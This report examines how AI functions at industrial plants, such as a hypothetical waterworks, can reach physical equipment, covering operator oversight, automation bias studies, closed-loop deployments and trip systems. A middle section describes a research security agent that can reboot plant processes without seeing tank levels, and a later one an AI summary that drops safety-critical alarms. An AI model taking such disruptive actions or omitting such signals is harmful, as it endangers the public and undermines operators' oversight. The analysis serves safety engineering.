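Most of the AI governance guidance an operator will find was written for offices. According to Industrial Cyber, critical infrastructure operators tend to have more mature oversight, but manufacturers and less developed industrial sectors largely borrow IT frameworks not designed for OT. CSET's workshop found that organisations were often unsure how to use NIST's AI framework together with its cybersecurity framework. An operator can follow such frameworks and still not record how an AI system's output could affect physical equipment, such as a pump.

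Companies report weak preparation for AI risks. In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise*, 32% of energy, resources and industrial companies considered themselves highly prepared for AI risk and governance. Grant Thornton's *Manufacturing insights* (2026) found that 7% of manufacturers had a tested plan for responding to an AI incident. Neither figure measures whether companies have traced AI outputs to the machines they can affect, but a company without an incident plan has probably not done this mapping either.

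Most operators face no regulatory penalty for leaving the mapping out. The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, and the EU's draft test would probably leave all five functions at the works outside the high-risk category. Some managers may also be waiting for firmer rules, because they expect a regulator to prescribe a format and don't want to invent one now. Fortinet's *2026 State of Operational Technology and Cybersecurity Report* (2026) found a 20-point shift towards expecting new cybersecurity regulation in two to five years rather than later.

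### Pressure from above

Robert Lee is the chief executive of Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), he argues that boards, executives and investors are pushing AI from supporting roles into control loops. As a result, he says, engineers have less time for testing, companies scrutinise new vendors less, and plants become more complex than their staff have ever had to manage.

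Lee adds that many plants can't reconstruct an incident even now, because their monitoring covers only office IT or they have invested too little in monitoring the plant itself. AI then adds automated decisions to plants whose records are already poor. If A underdosed the water for a week and nobody had logged its inputs, engineers might never learn whether the thermometer, the model or the dosing pump caused the error. Lee also asks what happens if an AI product suddenly disappears because its market collapses, and advises operators to document what depends on AI and keep the ability to run without it.

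The claim about speed has some support. In the SANS (2024) survey, 10% of respondents used AI in their OT security. Two years later, 33.8% of respondents to Takepoint's survey used it for threat detection alone. The two surveys reached different people, so the real growth may be smaller. In the Cisco survey, 61% of industrial organisations run AI in live operations, while 20% call their deployments mature (RCR Wireless, 2026). The same respondents named security as the biggest barrier to adopting AI, which suggests that caution still slows some projects.

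Lee gives no measurements of how testing times have changed. The essay's main figure is about ransomware, which companies with comprehensive OT monitoring detected and contained in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. The figure comes from Dragos's own report, and companies that pay for thorough monitoring probably also have better staff and plans. Lee has an obvious interest in recommending that companies buy monitoring, but the advice to document AI dependencies requires no purchase and is close to the mapping described here.

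Senior people may also underestimate the need for the mapping. According to Zorz, every security leader who answered the SANS survey expected their plants to keep running if an attacker compromised all of the company's IT. Only 15% of practitioners were sure they could run critical processes by hand beyond 48 hours, while 34% thought they partly could and 40% didn't know. SANS asked the two groups different questions, and fewer leaders responded, so these results only suggest a gap in confidence. But a manager who believes staff can always take over by hand will see little reason to study what happens when the AI is wrong.

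### A security tool that reboots the process

Operators buy many AI tools for planning, maintenance or security, and so don't think of them as controlling anything. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) gives a clear example, an AI agent trained to defend a small plant against intruders. The plant has two water tanks, each with its own controller, and three control-room computers that can operate both. It exists only in software that imitates the machines and their network.

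Every 30 seconds the agent receives six counts of data packets: one for traffic between the parts of the network, one for each control-room computer and one for each tank's controller. It uses these to estimate how far an intruder has got, then picks one of seven actions. It can do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything at once.

A reset reboots the target and changes its password and network address, which can interrupt the process for a while. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the effect from the operator's side: "the plant absorbs the outage".

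None of the six numbers is a water level. An operator would normally look at the tank before rebooting its controller, but the agent can't.

Le and Stadler trained the agent by trial and error to keep a running penalty as low as possible:

| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| An intruder has scanned a control-room computer | 0.2 per period |
| An intruder has broken into it | 1.5 per period |
| An intruder has learned from it how to control the tanks | 3.5 per period |
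| An intruder has tampered with a tank process | 10 per period |
| The agent resets a computer | 2 |
| The agent resets a tank process | 3 |
| The agent resets everything | 12 |

The penalty for resetting a tank process is 3 whether the tank is full or nearly empty. At the hypothetical waterworks, a similar agent would assign the same penalty to rebooting the pump controller at midnight, when the reservoir has plenty of water, as at ten on the hot morning.

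The penalties also affect how sure the agent must be of tampering before it acts. Le and Stadler compare the agent with a simple rule that resets a process when the expected penalty for tampering exceeds a threshold based on the penalty for resetting. If tampering carries a penalty of 10 and the threshold is 3, the rule acts once the estimated probability of tampering passes 30%, so it would reboot a process that was estimated to be almost 70% likely to be fine. The trained agent also takes later penalties into account, so its threshold may differ.

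To train the agent, Le and Stadler recorded 40,000 periods of traffic over 14 days and used them to build a faster simulation. Training took about an hour on a laptop processor. They then tested the agent in the imitation plant against three kinds of attacker: one that went straight for the tanks, one that explored first, and one that avoided recently reset machines. The agent played 20 rounds of 50 minutes against each. The best version ended with a total penalty close to that of an agent that could see everything the attacker did.

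This is a good result as security research, but it leaves out most of what an operator would want to know. Every test round had an attacker in it, so the tests don't show how often the agent would reboot a healthy process on an ordinary day. A single total also doesn't separate damage by the intruder from disruption by the agent. In the model, resets take effect immediately, and the best version depends on a description of how the attacker behaves, as Pogorelec points out. Le and Stadler write that the work "currently does not consider operational safety". They plan to add safety constraints and test the agent on an industrial testbed.

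If a vendor turned this agent into a product, the security department would probably choose it, evaluate it on how well it stopped intruders, and approve it. Nobody would have an obvious reason to involve the process-safety engineers. Staff asked to list the AI that controls the pumps might well leave the agent out, even though it can reboot the whole plant.

Broadly similar products are already in use. In the Takepoint survey, 5.0% of respondents had an AI agent in production for some OT security function and another 16.2% were running a trial. Those agents may have much narrower powers than the KTH agent.

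Less dramatic tools can gradually become part of control, as D would if the night shift came to rely on it. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, an opinion article without data, adds that operators rarely document such a change.

### When a full study costs more than it saves

Some operators have good reasons to skip the mapping. TrustedSec cites a US analysis in which about 87% of manufacturing facilities had not meaningfully adopted AI, so most would have little to map. Plants that do use AI may have many AI functions that only produce reports.

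If a full study of one function takes five people three days, a company with forty AI functions would need 600 person-days to study them all. If thirty of those functions have no route to the equipment, the company would spend three-quarters of that time finding nothing, and the money could have paid for a second thermometer and a float switch.

Delaying an AI detector also carries risk. In the SANS survey, 34% of respondents had an OT cyber incident in the past year, and 72% of those incidents caused downtime. At that incident rate, a plant that postpones a detector for six months has nearly a one in five chance of an incident before the detector is running. Dedicated OT detection platforms caught 38% of the incidents, more than any other method. Partly for such reasons, the OT Cyber Coalition, after roundtables with nearly 70 participants, wants the US government to make it easier to use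 AI defences in plants.

This is a convincing argument for installing tools that only monitor, but not for letting them act. Pogorelec suggests that a plant could use the part of the KTH agent that estimates the probability that an intruder has broken into each machine, and show staff the results. The works could install such a display this month and study the reset function before switching it on.

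A quick screen can pick out the functions that don't need a full study. Two people, one from operations and one who knows the network, might spend an hour on each function, or ten working days in total for all forty. They can leave out the full study if they can show that:

- the function's account can't change a setpoint, acknowledge an alarm, or stop, reboot or disconnect a device, and somebody has tried;
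- no other software uses the output automatically;
- nobody uses the output to decide how to run, test or repair equipment;
- the plant and its network carry on normally if the function stops or malfunctions;
- no safeguard relies on it, and nobody has dropped an inspection or an alarm because of it;
- the vendor can't change any of these answers without the operator's agreement.

An answer of "we don't know" has to count as a failure, or the screen would pass the functions nobody understands. All five functions at the works fail the screen because A and E can act on devices, the scheduling software loads B's forecast automatically, and people use C and D to plan maintenance and respond to alarms.

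An alert-only version of E would also fail if a security analyst could disconnect a controller after reading an alert. The works could still install this version immediately by barring analysts from disconnecting a dosing or pump controller without the operator's approval. It would then have only one short route to examine, which is far less work than a full study.

### What would show how common and how costly the omission is

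Apart from Takepoint's question, the surveys measure things that make mapping harder or more urgent. Most of the companies that paid for the surveys also sell products or advice in the field.

| Survey | Who answered | Who paid | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takepoint Research | People in industrial cybersecurity | Nozomi Networks, BlastWave and Industrial Cyber were sponsors | Whether the maps include indirect routes such as B's |
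| SANS 2026, as Zorz reports it | 696 practitioners and a smaller group of leaders | Sponsors include the security company Claroty | Whether AI has made manual operation harder |
| Cisco | More than 1,000 OT decision-makers in 19 countries | Cisco | What the live AI can do to equipment, and anything about companies with revenue under $100 million |
| Fortinet | More than 700 OT professionals | Fortinet | Which AI functions run on the equipment |
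| Deloitte | 3,235 directors and executives in six industries | Deloitte | Whether companies that feel prepared really are |

A better survey would draw operators at random from a regulator's list, including small ones. The surveyors would first establish whether each plant uses AI in its OT, then ask to see the map. With 400 replies from plants that use AI, a result of 12% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. At some plants, an independent team should trace the AI functions and count the routes the operator's map missed.

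The consequences of skipping the mapping are harder to measure, because incident reports would have to record whether an AI output contributed and whether the operator had already traced that output's route. CSET's workshop found in 2024 that it was unclear what counted as an AI incident, which incidents companies should report, and which channels they should use to share safety problems.

A company with many sites could test the effect of mapping by starting with a randomly chosen half of them. Serious accidents alone would be too rare to show much. If 1% of unmapped sites had a serious AI-related interruption each year and mapping halved that rate, 100 mapped and 100 unmapped sites would together have about one or two a year. The company would have to count smaller failures too, such as setpoints that a controller rejected, delayed safety tests and alarms missing from a summary. It should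 also log the hours each map takes, since the case for skipping mapping depends on how long it takes.

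## Does advice to a human operator count as reaching the process?

An operator has to decide early in the mapping how to treat C and D, which change nothing at the works until a person acts on them.

People who write fixed rules tend to think that AI advice doesn't reach the process if a person must approve it. The suppliers' bright line allows generative AI to guide a reactor crew as long as a "command broker" decides, and the European Commission's draft leaves out outage warnings partly because the operator decides what to do. Engineers who use STPA disagree, since they treat D's recommendations as commands. Koelemij partly supports both views. He writes that "advice can still influence action", for example by changing how staff read alarms or set maintenance priorities, but he also calls the human "the final barrier between the recommendation and the consequence".

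Advice can have a route to the process even when a human operator acts as a barrier on that route. The person who approves the advice belongs on the map as a safeguard, alongside the alarms and trips. Anyone who deletes the route because of that approval is assuming that the person never fails. How often the person does fail is still disputed.

### What approval is worth

Suppose an advisory function makes 1,000 recommendations a year, 1% of them are wrong, and the operator accepts 30% of the wrong ones:

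1,000 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 3 wrong actions a year

Without operator approval, all ten wrong recommendations would be carried out. Preventing seven of them is valuable, but it is less than the tenfold risk reduction that layer of protection analysis (LOPA) requires of a protection layer. To count as one, the operator would have to accept no more than 10% of the wrong recommendations.

The vendor may be able to supply the first two numbers. The acceptance rate has to be measured, and it can change when the AI improves. *Automated decision aids* describes an experiment with aids that were right 75% or 95% of the time. People mostly treated the less reliable aid as an adviser, but let the more reliable one feed directly into their decisions. If D's vendor halved the AI's error rate to 0.5%, but the operators came to trust it enough to accept 60% of its wrong recommendations, the works would still have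 three wrong actions a year.

### Why the operator may be a good barrier

The operator knows things that no AI function at the works receives. For example, a colleague may have said on the radio that the dosing pump is dismantled. The operator can also check a gauge and has the authority to refuse the AI's advice. CISA and its partners recommend human involvement for similar reasons, and add that it keeps people trained for an emergency.

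*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that people and advisory AI tend to fail in different ways. Tired people overlook things, while the AI more often raises false alarms. If the operator and D each independently miss one dangerous condition in ten, together they miss only one in a hundred. If the operator looks only where D points, the pair misses one in ten, which is no better than D alone. The paper accepts that uncritical deference is the most dangerous case.

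Professionals seem less prone to such deference than the general public. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker bias, and the four that found none also tested experts on suitable tasks.

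### Why the operator may be a poor one

On the night of the power dip, the lone operator faced a new alarm every two seconds. An operator under those conditions may approve an AI's advice without checking it, since that would mean reading the full alarm list on the neighbouring screen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

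Manual skill can also fade, as CISA and its partners warn, though they give no measurements. At the works, an operator who had watched A set the chlorine dose for three years would have had little reason to open the chemist's table. That operator would be less likely to notice a bad setpoint and might not know what to enter instead. The agencies hope that involvement will maintain operators' training, but that depends on what the operators do, because approving recommendations gives little practice in working without them.

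Finally, the operator can refuse only what D shows.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Most of the recent experiments come from medicine. Doctors are a reasonable stand-in for control-room operators because they are trained, busy and responsible for the result. However, a written case stays the same while a doctor reads it, whereas a problem in a control room can get worse while the operator decides what to do.

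Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of those cases (35%).

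When physicians thought that at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, they gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so the questions where they saw support may simply have been harder. Still, the result raises a concern about CISA and its partners' suggestion that operators ask for AI outputs that document how the AI reached its decision, because an explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. The agencies say it is an open question whether such techniques are adequate for industrial plants.

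*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a higher acceptance rate, with participants following about 61% of the AI's wrong advice. They overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice with one display and 35.4% with another, and richer displays didn't help them tell good advice from bad. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of all trials. About two-thirds of those overrides rejected good advice, so the override rate alone might falsely reassure a plant manager.

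The rate was much lower in the randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those the pathologists adopted its error and did worse as a result. That is one in ten of the wrong predictions, or 2.3 harmful acceptances per thousand observations, close to the invented figure of three.

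| Experiment | Share of wrong advice accepted | Wrong actions a year, if ten recommendations are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 61% | 6 |
| Chanda and colleagues, all cases in which the physician was right at first | 35% | 3 to 4 |
| The same, when a source seemed to support the wrong answer | 65% | 6 to 7 |
| The same, when no source seemed to support it | 8% | About 1 |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 10%, counting only harmful acceptances | 1 |

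The invented 30% is therefore plausible, but the range is too wide for a plant to borrow a figure from somebody else's experiment.

Some published rates also have the wrong denominator for this calculation. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts switched from a right assessment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments, and from wrong to right in 29. The 38 switches give an automation bias rate of about 7%, but that is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials of an identification task, and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. Neither study's figures can replace the 30% in the calculation. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make the experts switch to wrong answers more often, but it did make their errors larger.

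Training people about AI doesn't solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and about 70% did. Those given advice with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those given sound advice.

### Evidence from control rooms

In a 1992 flight-simulator experiment, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that wasn't on fire, and 75% of them did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Because people also make mistakes without AI, only the difference between the two rates can be attributed to the automated advice.

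There is less evidence from process control. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe an experiment in which 92 people, mainly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three emergencies. One of the four groups had an AI system that recommended actions. Many in that group preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures, and several didn't immediately notice the AI's suggestions. When the suggestions seemed to conflict with the procedures, participants stopped using the AI.

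These people did not defer blindly to the AI, but some of them turned to it only when they had no time to follow the procedures, which is also when they had the least time to check its advice.

In the second emergency, participants with AI support took an average of 63 seconds to switch a faulty valve to manual, compared with 267 seconds for those without it. However, the supported group did worse when researchers interrupted them to ask what was happening in the plant. The two groups rated their own awareness about equally, so the people who understood less apparently didn't realise it. The experiment didn't include deliberately wrong advice, so it doesn't measure how often operators accept such advice.

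Designers of grid software have tried to avoid the yes-or-no choice. GridOptions shows operators the evidence on several options, which is meant to reduce both excessive trust and excessive suspicion, according to Leyli-abadi and colleagues. The design is sensible, but the physicians' experience with sources suggests a need to test whether on-screen evidence makes operators more critical or only more confident.

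### What the AI leaves out

All these acceptance rates concern errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the AI didn't report it. An operator who refuses all wrong advice can still make errors of omission, because in those cases there is no advice to refuse.

They need a separate calculation. Suppose 40 important alarms sound in a year, D leaves out one in twenty, and the operator finds half of the missing ones on the full list:

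40 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1 missed alarm a year

The relevant measure is the share of D's omissions that the operator finds. The formaldehyde experiment suggests this share may be low, since people who pay less attention to the plant are less likely to notice an omission in a summary.

The instructions given to D may cause it to omit information. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes how AI models with a narrow task can leave out safety-critical signals that they would otherwise report. D may answer correctly when the vendor asks whether the dosing pump has stopped, but fail to mention the pump when told to summarise a supply disturbance. The works should therefore test D on the summaries it writes at night, not on its answers to direct questions.

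*FlowExtract* (2026), a study of how to extract procedures from maintenance flowcharts, cites earlier research in which training reduced errors of commission but did little to reduce omissions. It also reports that people who check AI output notice missing information more easily than wrong information. That may well be true of someone who can compare the output with the original flowchart, but an operator with sixty alarms won't check the summary line by line. A separate panel for important alarms would probably help more than training.

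### Levels of automation

The word "advisory" makes omissions easy to overlook because it describes only the end of a decision. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages, and designers can automate each to a different degree. D automates the early stages almost as fully as A does.

| Stage | A, chlorine optimiser | D, alarm assistant |
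|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High | High: it reads every alarm |
| Analysing it | High | High: it decides which alarms matter |
| Choosing an action | High | Medium: it recommends one |
| Carrying it out | High | None |

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used a ten-level scale for automating the choice of an action. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the option before carrying it out. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. D is at level 4, while B's schedule is close to level 6 because it runs unless the night operator steps in. They recommend that designers judge each level first by its effects on people, including complacency and lost skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences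 of errors.

More recent proposals start from the consequences and the time available. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe four kinds of oversight for critical infrastructure:

- The AI acts alone within preset safety limits when people would be too slow, as in balancing electrical loads within milliseconds.
- A person supervises and can interrupt. They suggest this for steady operation and predictive maintenance.
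- A person must approve each action first. They suggest this for restoring service and for other decisions where a mistake could do great harm.
- People set the goals and limits, and the AI works within them. This is for crises.

Supervision and approval differ in practice when the person does nothing. If sixty alarms distract the operator, B's schedule still runs, but a restart that D recommends has to wait for approval.

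Sharma and Pursiainen argue for their scheme but don't test which kind of oversight works best, and C shows that the scheme's categories can be too broad. Supervision is adequate for most of C's proposals, as Sharma and Pursiainen suggest for predictive maintenance, but someone should have to approve any proposal that would delay a trip test. The works should choose the kind of oversight for each output separately, even when several outputs come from the same software.

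### When to credit a person's approval

The route stays on the map whatever happens. The works should count approval as a protection layer against wrong advice only if it meets four conditions:

1. **There is time to check.** Staff should time the check and compare it with the time before the action becomes irreversible. For D's restart, the check has to come before the pumps start.
2. **The operator has an independent source of information.** It might be a flow meter, the full alarm list or a phone call. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. The AI's explanation of its advice doesn't count.
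3. **Staff have a record of refusing wrong advice.** They should refuse at least nine in ten wrong recommendations without also refusing many good ones.
4. **Staff practise without the AI.** They should have done the same job by hand recently enough to know what a sensible answer looks like.

The refusal record takes the most work to compile. If operators refuse all 29 of 29 wrong recommendations, the works can be 95% confident that their acceptance rate is below 10%. If they accept one, the works needs 46 wrong recommendations to reach the same confidence. At ten wrong recommendations a year, collecting 29 would take about three years, and somebody would have to recognise each one as wrong. A supervisor can collect them much faster by planting errors in simulator exercises, though people who know they are being tested are probably more careful than usual.

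The works should also log each refusal during normal operation and the operator's reason for it. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) examines a related use of data on operators' behaviour, predicting whether they will respond correctly to alarms.

| Output | Time to check | Independent source | Refusals of wrong advice | Practice without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's overhaul dates | Weeks | The record of trip tests, which the planner doesn't see | No record | Only if someone still plans overhauls at fixed intervals |
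| D's recommended restart | A few minutes, if the procedure requires a check first | The full alarm list and the dosing pump's own panel | No record | Only if the works regularly switches D off |
| B's pump schedule | Eighty minutes after the low-level alarm | The reservoir level | Nobody has to approve the schedule | Only if staff sometimes run the fixed schedule |

None of the three qualifies for credit yet. The people involved still prevent some accidents, so they stay on the map as safeguards, with no number assigned. A and E aren't in the table because nobody approves what they do.

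### Trials that could settle the dispute

Checking the advice alone can't settle whether it reaches the process. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework, evaluates language models' advice in process plants by testing it against a plant's procedures and safety constraints. It lists as a limitation that automation bias and alarm fatigue still require studies with operators.

The most useful trial would randomly assign working control-room operators to have no AI, a single AI recommendation, or several AI options with the evidence for and against each. Every operator would face the same emergency, and the advice in both AI groups would favour the same wrong action. If the AI groups took that action no more often than the group without AI, that would be good evidence that, for that task, requiring human approval prevents the advice from reaching the process. If they took it much more often, the advice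 would clearly be reaching the process.

A trial would need about 62 operators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 30% and 10%. That is larger than the medical trials, such as the one with 44 physicians or the one with 72 in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, but several utilities could run it together.

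A second trial should vary the AI's reliability, because an operator who sees a mistake every few minutes stays suspicious. An AI that makes a recommendation every five minutes and is right 99% of the time will make about one error per eight-hour shift. Short experiments with frequent errors may therefore underestimate how often operators accept rare ones.

Researchers could use the same simulators to measure how omissions affect operators. They would remove one important alarm from the AI's summary and compare operators who have the full alarm list on a neighbouring screen with operators who have a separate alarm panel.

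Measuring skill loss would take a longer trial. For six months, half of the operators would work one shift a week without the AI while the others used it on every shift. All of them would then run the plant by hand in the simulator. If the operators who always used the AI did noticeably worse, plants would have evidence for scheduling shifts without it, and some idea of how many they need.

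## Do separate safety systems make the mapping unnecessary?

Sixty alarms can overwhelm an operator without affecting a trip. The chlorine trip at the works shuts off the feed when the concentration exceeds 3 milligrams per litre, whatever caused the overdose. If every dangerous condition had a trip like that, an AI error might waste chemicals or stop production, but it wouldn't hurt anyone. The operator could then ignore the forecasts, optimisers and assistants upstream and check only the trips.

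### The case for checking only the boundary

A trip is much easier to check than an AI function. A technician can test its sensor, threshold and valve in an afternoon, but nobody can test a neural network that way. ISA warns that machine learning has no well-established assurance regime, and *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) concludes that guaranteeing learned controllers will respect hard safety limits still requires a lot of research.

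*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) proposes a way to certify the controller itself. Its test either approves a trained controller or keeps the plant on conventional control, and is designed to limit how often bad controllers are approved. The evidence so far comes from a simulated papermaking process and a standard simulated chemical plant, whereas operators can already test a safety trip.

Trips also change less often than software. The works has to update its map whenever a vendor retrains a model or adds a feature, but the trip's threshold stays at 3. The trip even protects the town from AI that nobody has registered.

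### What closed-loop plants have done so far

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google let AI control the cooling in several of its data centres in 2018. Every five minutes, the AI read thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and discarded low-confidence actions. It checked its choice against the operators' limits, and the local control system checked it again before acting. If the AI broke a limit, the system moved to a neutral state, and staff could return to conventional rules at any time. Google also kept the AI within a narrower range than it could have used, and gave up some savings as a result. Even so, the improvement in energy efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months.

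On 17 January 2022, an AI from the automation company Yokogawa began controlling a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. It ran the column for 35 days, and the trial later continued for almost a year. According to Yokogawa (2023), the AI used 40% less steam than manual control, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023.

*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, describes how the company prepared an AI to control two valves that operators had been adjusting about every 15 minutes. Engineers trained the AI on a simulator. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and typing in the ones they accepted. The AI began controlling the valves directly only after this review. Fixed rules still limit it, the plant's alarms and automatic safety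 stops remain active, and operators can switch it off. An ENEOS manager reports more than four years of use without model-related problems.

More recent deployments follow a similar pattern:

- **Gas.** In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. The companies introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions. Early results show 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the gas), though the evaluation is still under way.
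- **Oil refining.** The vendor page Imubit's *Customers and results* counts more than 100 closed-loop controllers worldwide. One runs a catalytic cracker for MOL Group, which presented it in October 2026. It calculates setpoints continuously within limits that MOL's engineers set, and operators can take over. Imubit gives no savings figure for it.
- **Water.** WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a 2026 product that can adjust chemical doses, pumps and aeration by itself, with manual control always available. The savings of 15% to 20% for one new customer come from a simulation. Los Angeles County's sanitation districts are more cautious. Water Online (2026) reports that their 24-month study of AI disinfectant dosing will start in shadow mode, in which the AI calculates doses without applying them, before moving to automatic control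 under an operator's supervision.

These deployments are good evidence that AI can run valves for years inside limits that people set. They are weaker evidence that checking only the boundary is enough, because none of the companies relied on a trip alone. ENEOS's manager said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", and the company spent six months watching what the AI did upstream of the trip.

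The accident-free record is also too short to show that accidents are rare. After four years without an accident, the true rate at the ENEOS column could still be as high as 0.75 accidents a year, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 years would take about 30,000 accident-free years, or 300 years at each of 100 columns. The companies' accounts describe savings in detail but leave out how often a limit or a trip had to stop the AI.

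### Buncefield and Texas City

Two accidents from 2005, neither involving AI, show how separate protection can turn out not to be separate, or not to be enough.

On the night of 10 December, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot north of London was filling with petrol. It had a gauge for staff and an independent high-level switch that was meant to stop the flow automatically. *Buncefield why did it happen* (Brazier, 2011) summarises the official findings that the gauge stuck, the switch was inoperable, and the control room had no warning. Petrol overflowed, and the vapour exploded early the next morning.

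The gauge also fed the alarms, and IFSEC Global's *Poor maintenance and safety management caused Buncefield fire report finds* reports that three were affected. Counting the gauge, the three alarms and the switch gives five safeguards, but all except the switch depended on one float.

The switch was separate, but it failed for reasons that a drawing of the depot wouldn't have shown. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and the padlock was missing. According to IChemE, Britain's professional body for chemical engineers, the depot had fitted this new type of switch without a management of change review, and nobody really understood what the padlock was for. Staff had also run tanks for months without working switches. According to an accident diagram from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the gauge stuck so often that staff timed the filling with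 alarm clocks.

Buncefield is fair evidence for checking only the boundary, because a working switch would have prevented the explosion whatever was wrong with the gauge. The Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* therefore called for independent, automatic overflow prevention. But the depot already had a device meant to provide this. Checking the boundary would have meant checking the switch, its padlock, what the maintenance company knew and the most recent equipment change.

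At BP's Texas City refinery, workers overfilled a tower during a start-up on 23 March. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), lists 15 deaths and 180 injuries. CSB investigators had already found that nobody should have started the tower, because its level indicator, level alarm and a control valve had known faults. Earlier start-ups had repeatedly produced high liquid levels and pressures.

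The tower's relief valves opened as they should, but they sent flammable liquid to a drum whose stack vented into the open air, where it ignited. An inspector who checked only whether the valves would open would have passed them.

### How AI can reach the trip

**Shared measurements.** The works gave its trip a second analyser so that one faulty sensor couldn't disable both control and protection. But suppose both analysers draw from the same sample pipe, and the pipe blocks. Chlorine decays in standing water, so both readings fall. The dosing controller keeps adding chlorine to correct the fall, and the trip doesn't act because its analyser never reaches the trip point of 3.

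AI can create links of this kind without new pipes. At Big West Oil's refinery in Utah, an AI model estimates properties that staff could otherwise measure only with slow laboratory tests. PTQ (2025), a refining magazine, reports that the company built these estimates for its optimiser and now also uses them during start-ups to decide when a product is good enough for its final tank. This reuse is efficient, but if a plant also used an estimate to trigger an alarm or a trip, a single error could mislead the optimiser and disable the protection against that error.

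Technicians bypass the chlorine trip while they calibrate its analyser, and sometimes they forget to restore it. A bypass left on for two weeks a year disables the trip almost 4% of the time, compared with its normal failure probability of 1%. CISA and its partners list "safety-process bypasses" among the significant risks of bringing AI into industrial plants. D might make the problem worse without operating the bypass itself, by dropping the "trip bypassed" reminder from its summaries because it appears every shift and nobody acts on it.

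**Trip limits and test dates.** A trip can break without anyone noticing until the next test. When such failures are rare, the average probability that it won't work is roughly:

rate of hidden failures × time between tests ÷ 2

If the bearing trip develops a hidden fault 0.02 times a year and the crew tests it yearly, the probability that it fails when needed is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2, or 0.01. If C's advice gradually stretches the interval to two years, that probability doubles to 0.02, and so does the frequency of wrecked motors.

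AI can also affect the threshold. A tool that looks for unnecessary shutdowns might recommend raising the chlorine limit from 3 to 4. CISA and its partners suggest that "software safety thresholds" could shift from setpoints to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. They are discussing device monitoring, where anomaly detection may well catch subtler faults. But using it for a trip would mean replacing a fixed limit, which anyone can test, with a model that hardly anyone can test.

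In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia over a network and tried to change their programs with malware now called Triton. The controllers went into a safe state and shut down the plant, which led staff to investigate. The intruders could attempt this partly because a physical key switch on the controllers was set to allow programming.

Triton supports both sides. The trip failed safely, as its designers intended, but intruders had gained access to it. An AI agent with an engineer's account could have the same access without a break-in. The works can block both intruders and the agent by keeping the controller's key switch in the run position and locking the key away. E should also have no power over the safety controller.

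### How little sharing it takes

These links matter even when they are rare. Suppose a dangerous overdose occurs on average once every 10 years and the trip fails one time in 100. If the two are independent, an overdose gets past the trip on average once every 1,000 years.

Now suppose that 5% of the causes also disable the trip, as the blocked sample pipe does. Those cases always get through, and the trip still fails in 1% of the rest:

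(0.1 × 0.05) + (0.1 × 0.95 × 0.01) = about 0.006 a year

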